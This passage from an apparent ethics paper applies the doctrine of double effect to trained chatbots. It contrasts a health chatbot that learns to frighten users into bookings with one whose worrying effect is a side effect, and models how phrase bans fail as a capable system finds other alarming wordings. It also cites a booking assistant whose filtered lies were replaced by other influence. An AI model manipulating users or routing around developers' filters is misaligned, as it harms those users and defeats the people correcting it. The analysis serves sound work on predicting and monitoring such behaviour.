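They left out a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, because it requires difficult reasoning about hypothetical situations. In their simulations, a trolley threatened two people. With each death worth −1 and a threshold of 0.5, diverting the trolley onto a third person met all the remaining conditions. Pushing a third person in front of it failed only the condition on means.

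Unlike the causal definitions, this version keeps the doctrine's proportionality condition. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes another version that keeps it, in which Berreby and colleagues also prohibit actions whose overall effects are bad.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test for a means works less well for influence. It deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still follows. In the pushing case, nothing stops the trolley once the third person is deleted. But if the bad effect is a worried user, deleting the user also removes the good rating, so the test would class the worry as a means for chatbot 2. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition becomes less intuitive when two events involve the same objects. This is normally the case when a system influences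 the person who rates it. Intervening on the user's belief avoids the problem because it leaves the user in place.

They also conclude that nobody can verify that a complete black box complies with the doctrine. They imagine two self-driving systems with the same utility function and the same available actions, but one has learned to like killing dogs. Each has to hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. Only the system that doesn't like killing dogs complies. But the example also supports Thomson and Scanlon, since anyone standing in the road would want both cars to hit the dog. The car that likes killing dogs is alarming because of how it might behave when there is no person to avoid.

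### Objections to judging trained systems this way

If the doctrine makes an act wrong because of the agent's attitude, it may not apply to a chatbot. A system that has only learned to use alarming wording has no attitude about whether its users are available for its purposes. Carroll and colleagues stress that when they refer to an AI system's "intent", they are not making claims about its moral status or absolving its designers. People may also hold machines to different standards. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite an experiment by Malle and colleagues in which observers judged moral dilemmas differently when the central figure was a robot.

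The developers do have attitudes. A company that learns chatbot 1 gets its bookings by frightening people and keeps it running for that reason is itself using that fear as a means. Quinn's complaint then applies to the company. But this verdict depends on what the company knows and wants, so it could differ between two companies running identical software.

The doctrine is also hard to apply to a trained system because the system has several candidate objectives, and the doctrine provides no way to choose between them. Philosophers avoid this problem in the bomber cases by stipulating what each bomber is trying to achieve.

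It also seems to make no difference to the people affected. Over a million conversations, each health chatbot would give about 400,000 people a belief that the plain wording would not have given them. If users are independent, chance would rarely move that figure by more than 1,000. Anyone deciding how much compensation to pay, or whether to shut a service down today, has the same reasons to act in both cases. This is a strong objection to treating one harm as worse than the other, but it compares the chatbots only while neither changes.

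### Would the influence come back?

Foot noticed a practical difference between aiming at a harm and merely foreseeing it. If the man on the tram track clung to the side of the tunnel and survived, the driver would not jump off and kill him with a crowbar, but if the judge's victim was hard to hang, the judge would have to find another way to kill him. Bennett considers a similar argument, in which a terror bomber has a reason to drop a second bomb if a civilian survives the raid, while a tactical bomber may be glad that the civilian is alive.

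Neither Foot nor Bennett thinks this rescues the doctrine. Foot objects that it shows only a difference in how likely the harm is, whereas the doctrine should apply even when the harm is certain. Bennett adds that the tactical bomber also keeps following a course that leads to the civilian's death, evading defences and repairing equipment, for as long as he has any reason to.

These are good objections to a moral principle, but they do not count against using the distinction to make predictions. Developers need to know what will happen when they change their systems. Compagno proposes a test of this kind, called *interference*. To find out whether athletes train to win medals, a researcher could bar a random group from competitions and see whether they trained less.

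What the developer blocks affects whether a chatbot has an incentive to use worry as a means of getting bookings. If a nurse calms every user, worry no longer leads to bookings, so the incentive disappears. Banning only one alarming phrase leaves the chatbot with an incentive to worry users in another way.

In a simple model of how this could work, each chatbot chooses from a number of wordings, and a more capable chatbot can find more of them. The share of users that a wording worries is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Training leads chatbot 1 to the most worrying wording and chatbot 2 to the one with the best ratings. The table gives the expected percentage of worried users. In the middle column, a wording's ratings are unrelated to how many users it worries. In the last column, the share of users a wording worries is the average of its share of good ratings and an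 unrelated random number.

| | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2, unrelated | Chatbot 2, linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording available | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 9 wordings available | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| 99 wordings available | 99 | 50 | 74.5 |
| 99 available, but the developer bans the favourite | 98 | 50 | 74 |

When worrying users is a means, a more capable chatbot worries more of them, and banning its favourite wording hardly reduces the worry. When worry is an unrelated side effect, capability makes no difference to it. If chatbot 2's favourite wording happened to worry 90 per cent of users and the developer banned it, the replacement would worry 50 per cent on average. If the developer instead banned every wording that worried more than 60 per cent of users, chatbot 1 would settle at about 59 per cent, while the version of chatbot 2 whose worry is an unrelated side effect would average 30 per cent.

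The last column shows where the argument weakens. Chatbot 2's objective doesn't reward worry, but worry still increases with capability because the same vividness produces both worry and good ratings. Worry also returns after a ban for this reason, so banning individual phrases would fail here too. The difference is that chatbot 2's developers could still switch to something like the friendly wording, and training would not undo the change.

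Training does not always restore a means that a developer has blocked. It optimizes for the objective, which a system may be able to reach in several ways. After Williams and colleagues filtered out their booking assistant's lies, for example, training replaced them with a different kind of influence. Chatbot 1 might similarly switch to vouchers if they brought in as many bookings. A developer who has blocked one harmful means should therefore monitor the system for other kinds of influence as well as for the return of the blocked one.

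The prediction also requires something that is still searching for ways to raise the objective, such as further training, a company that keeps testing new versions, or a chatbot that plans. If training has ended and chatbot 1 follows only a fixed rule, a filter that removes its alarming phrases may work permanently, even though the worry was once a means.
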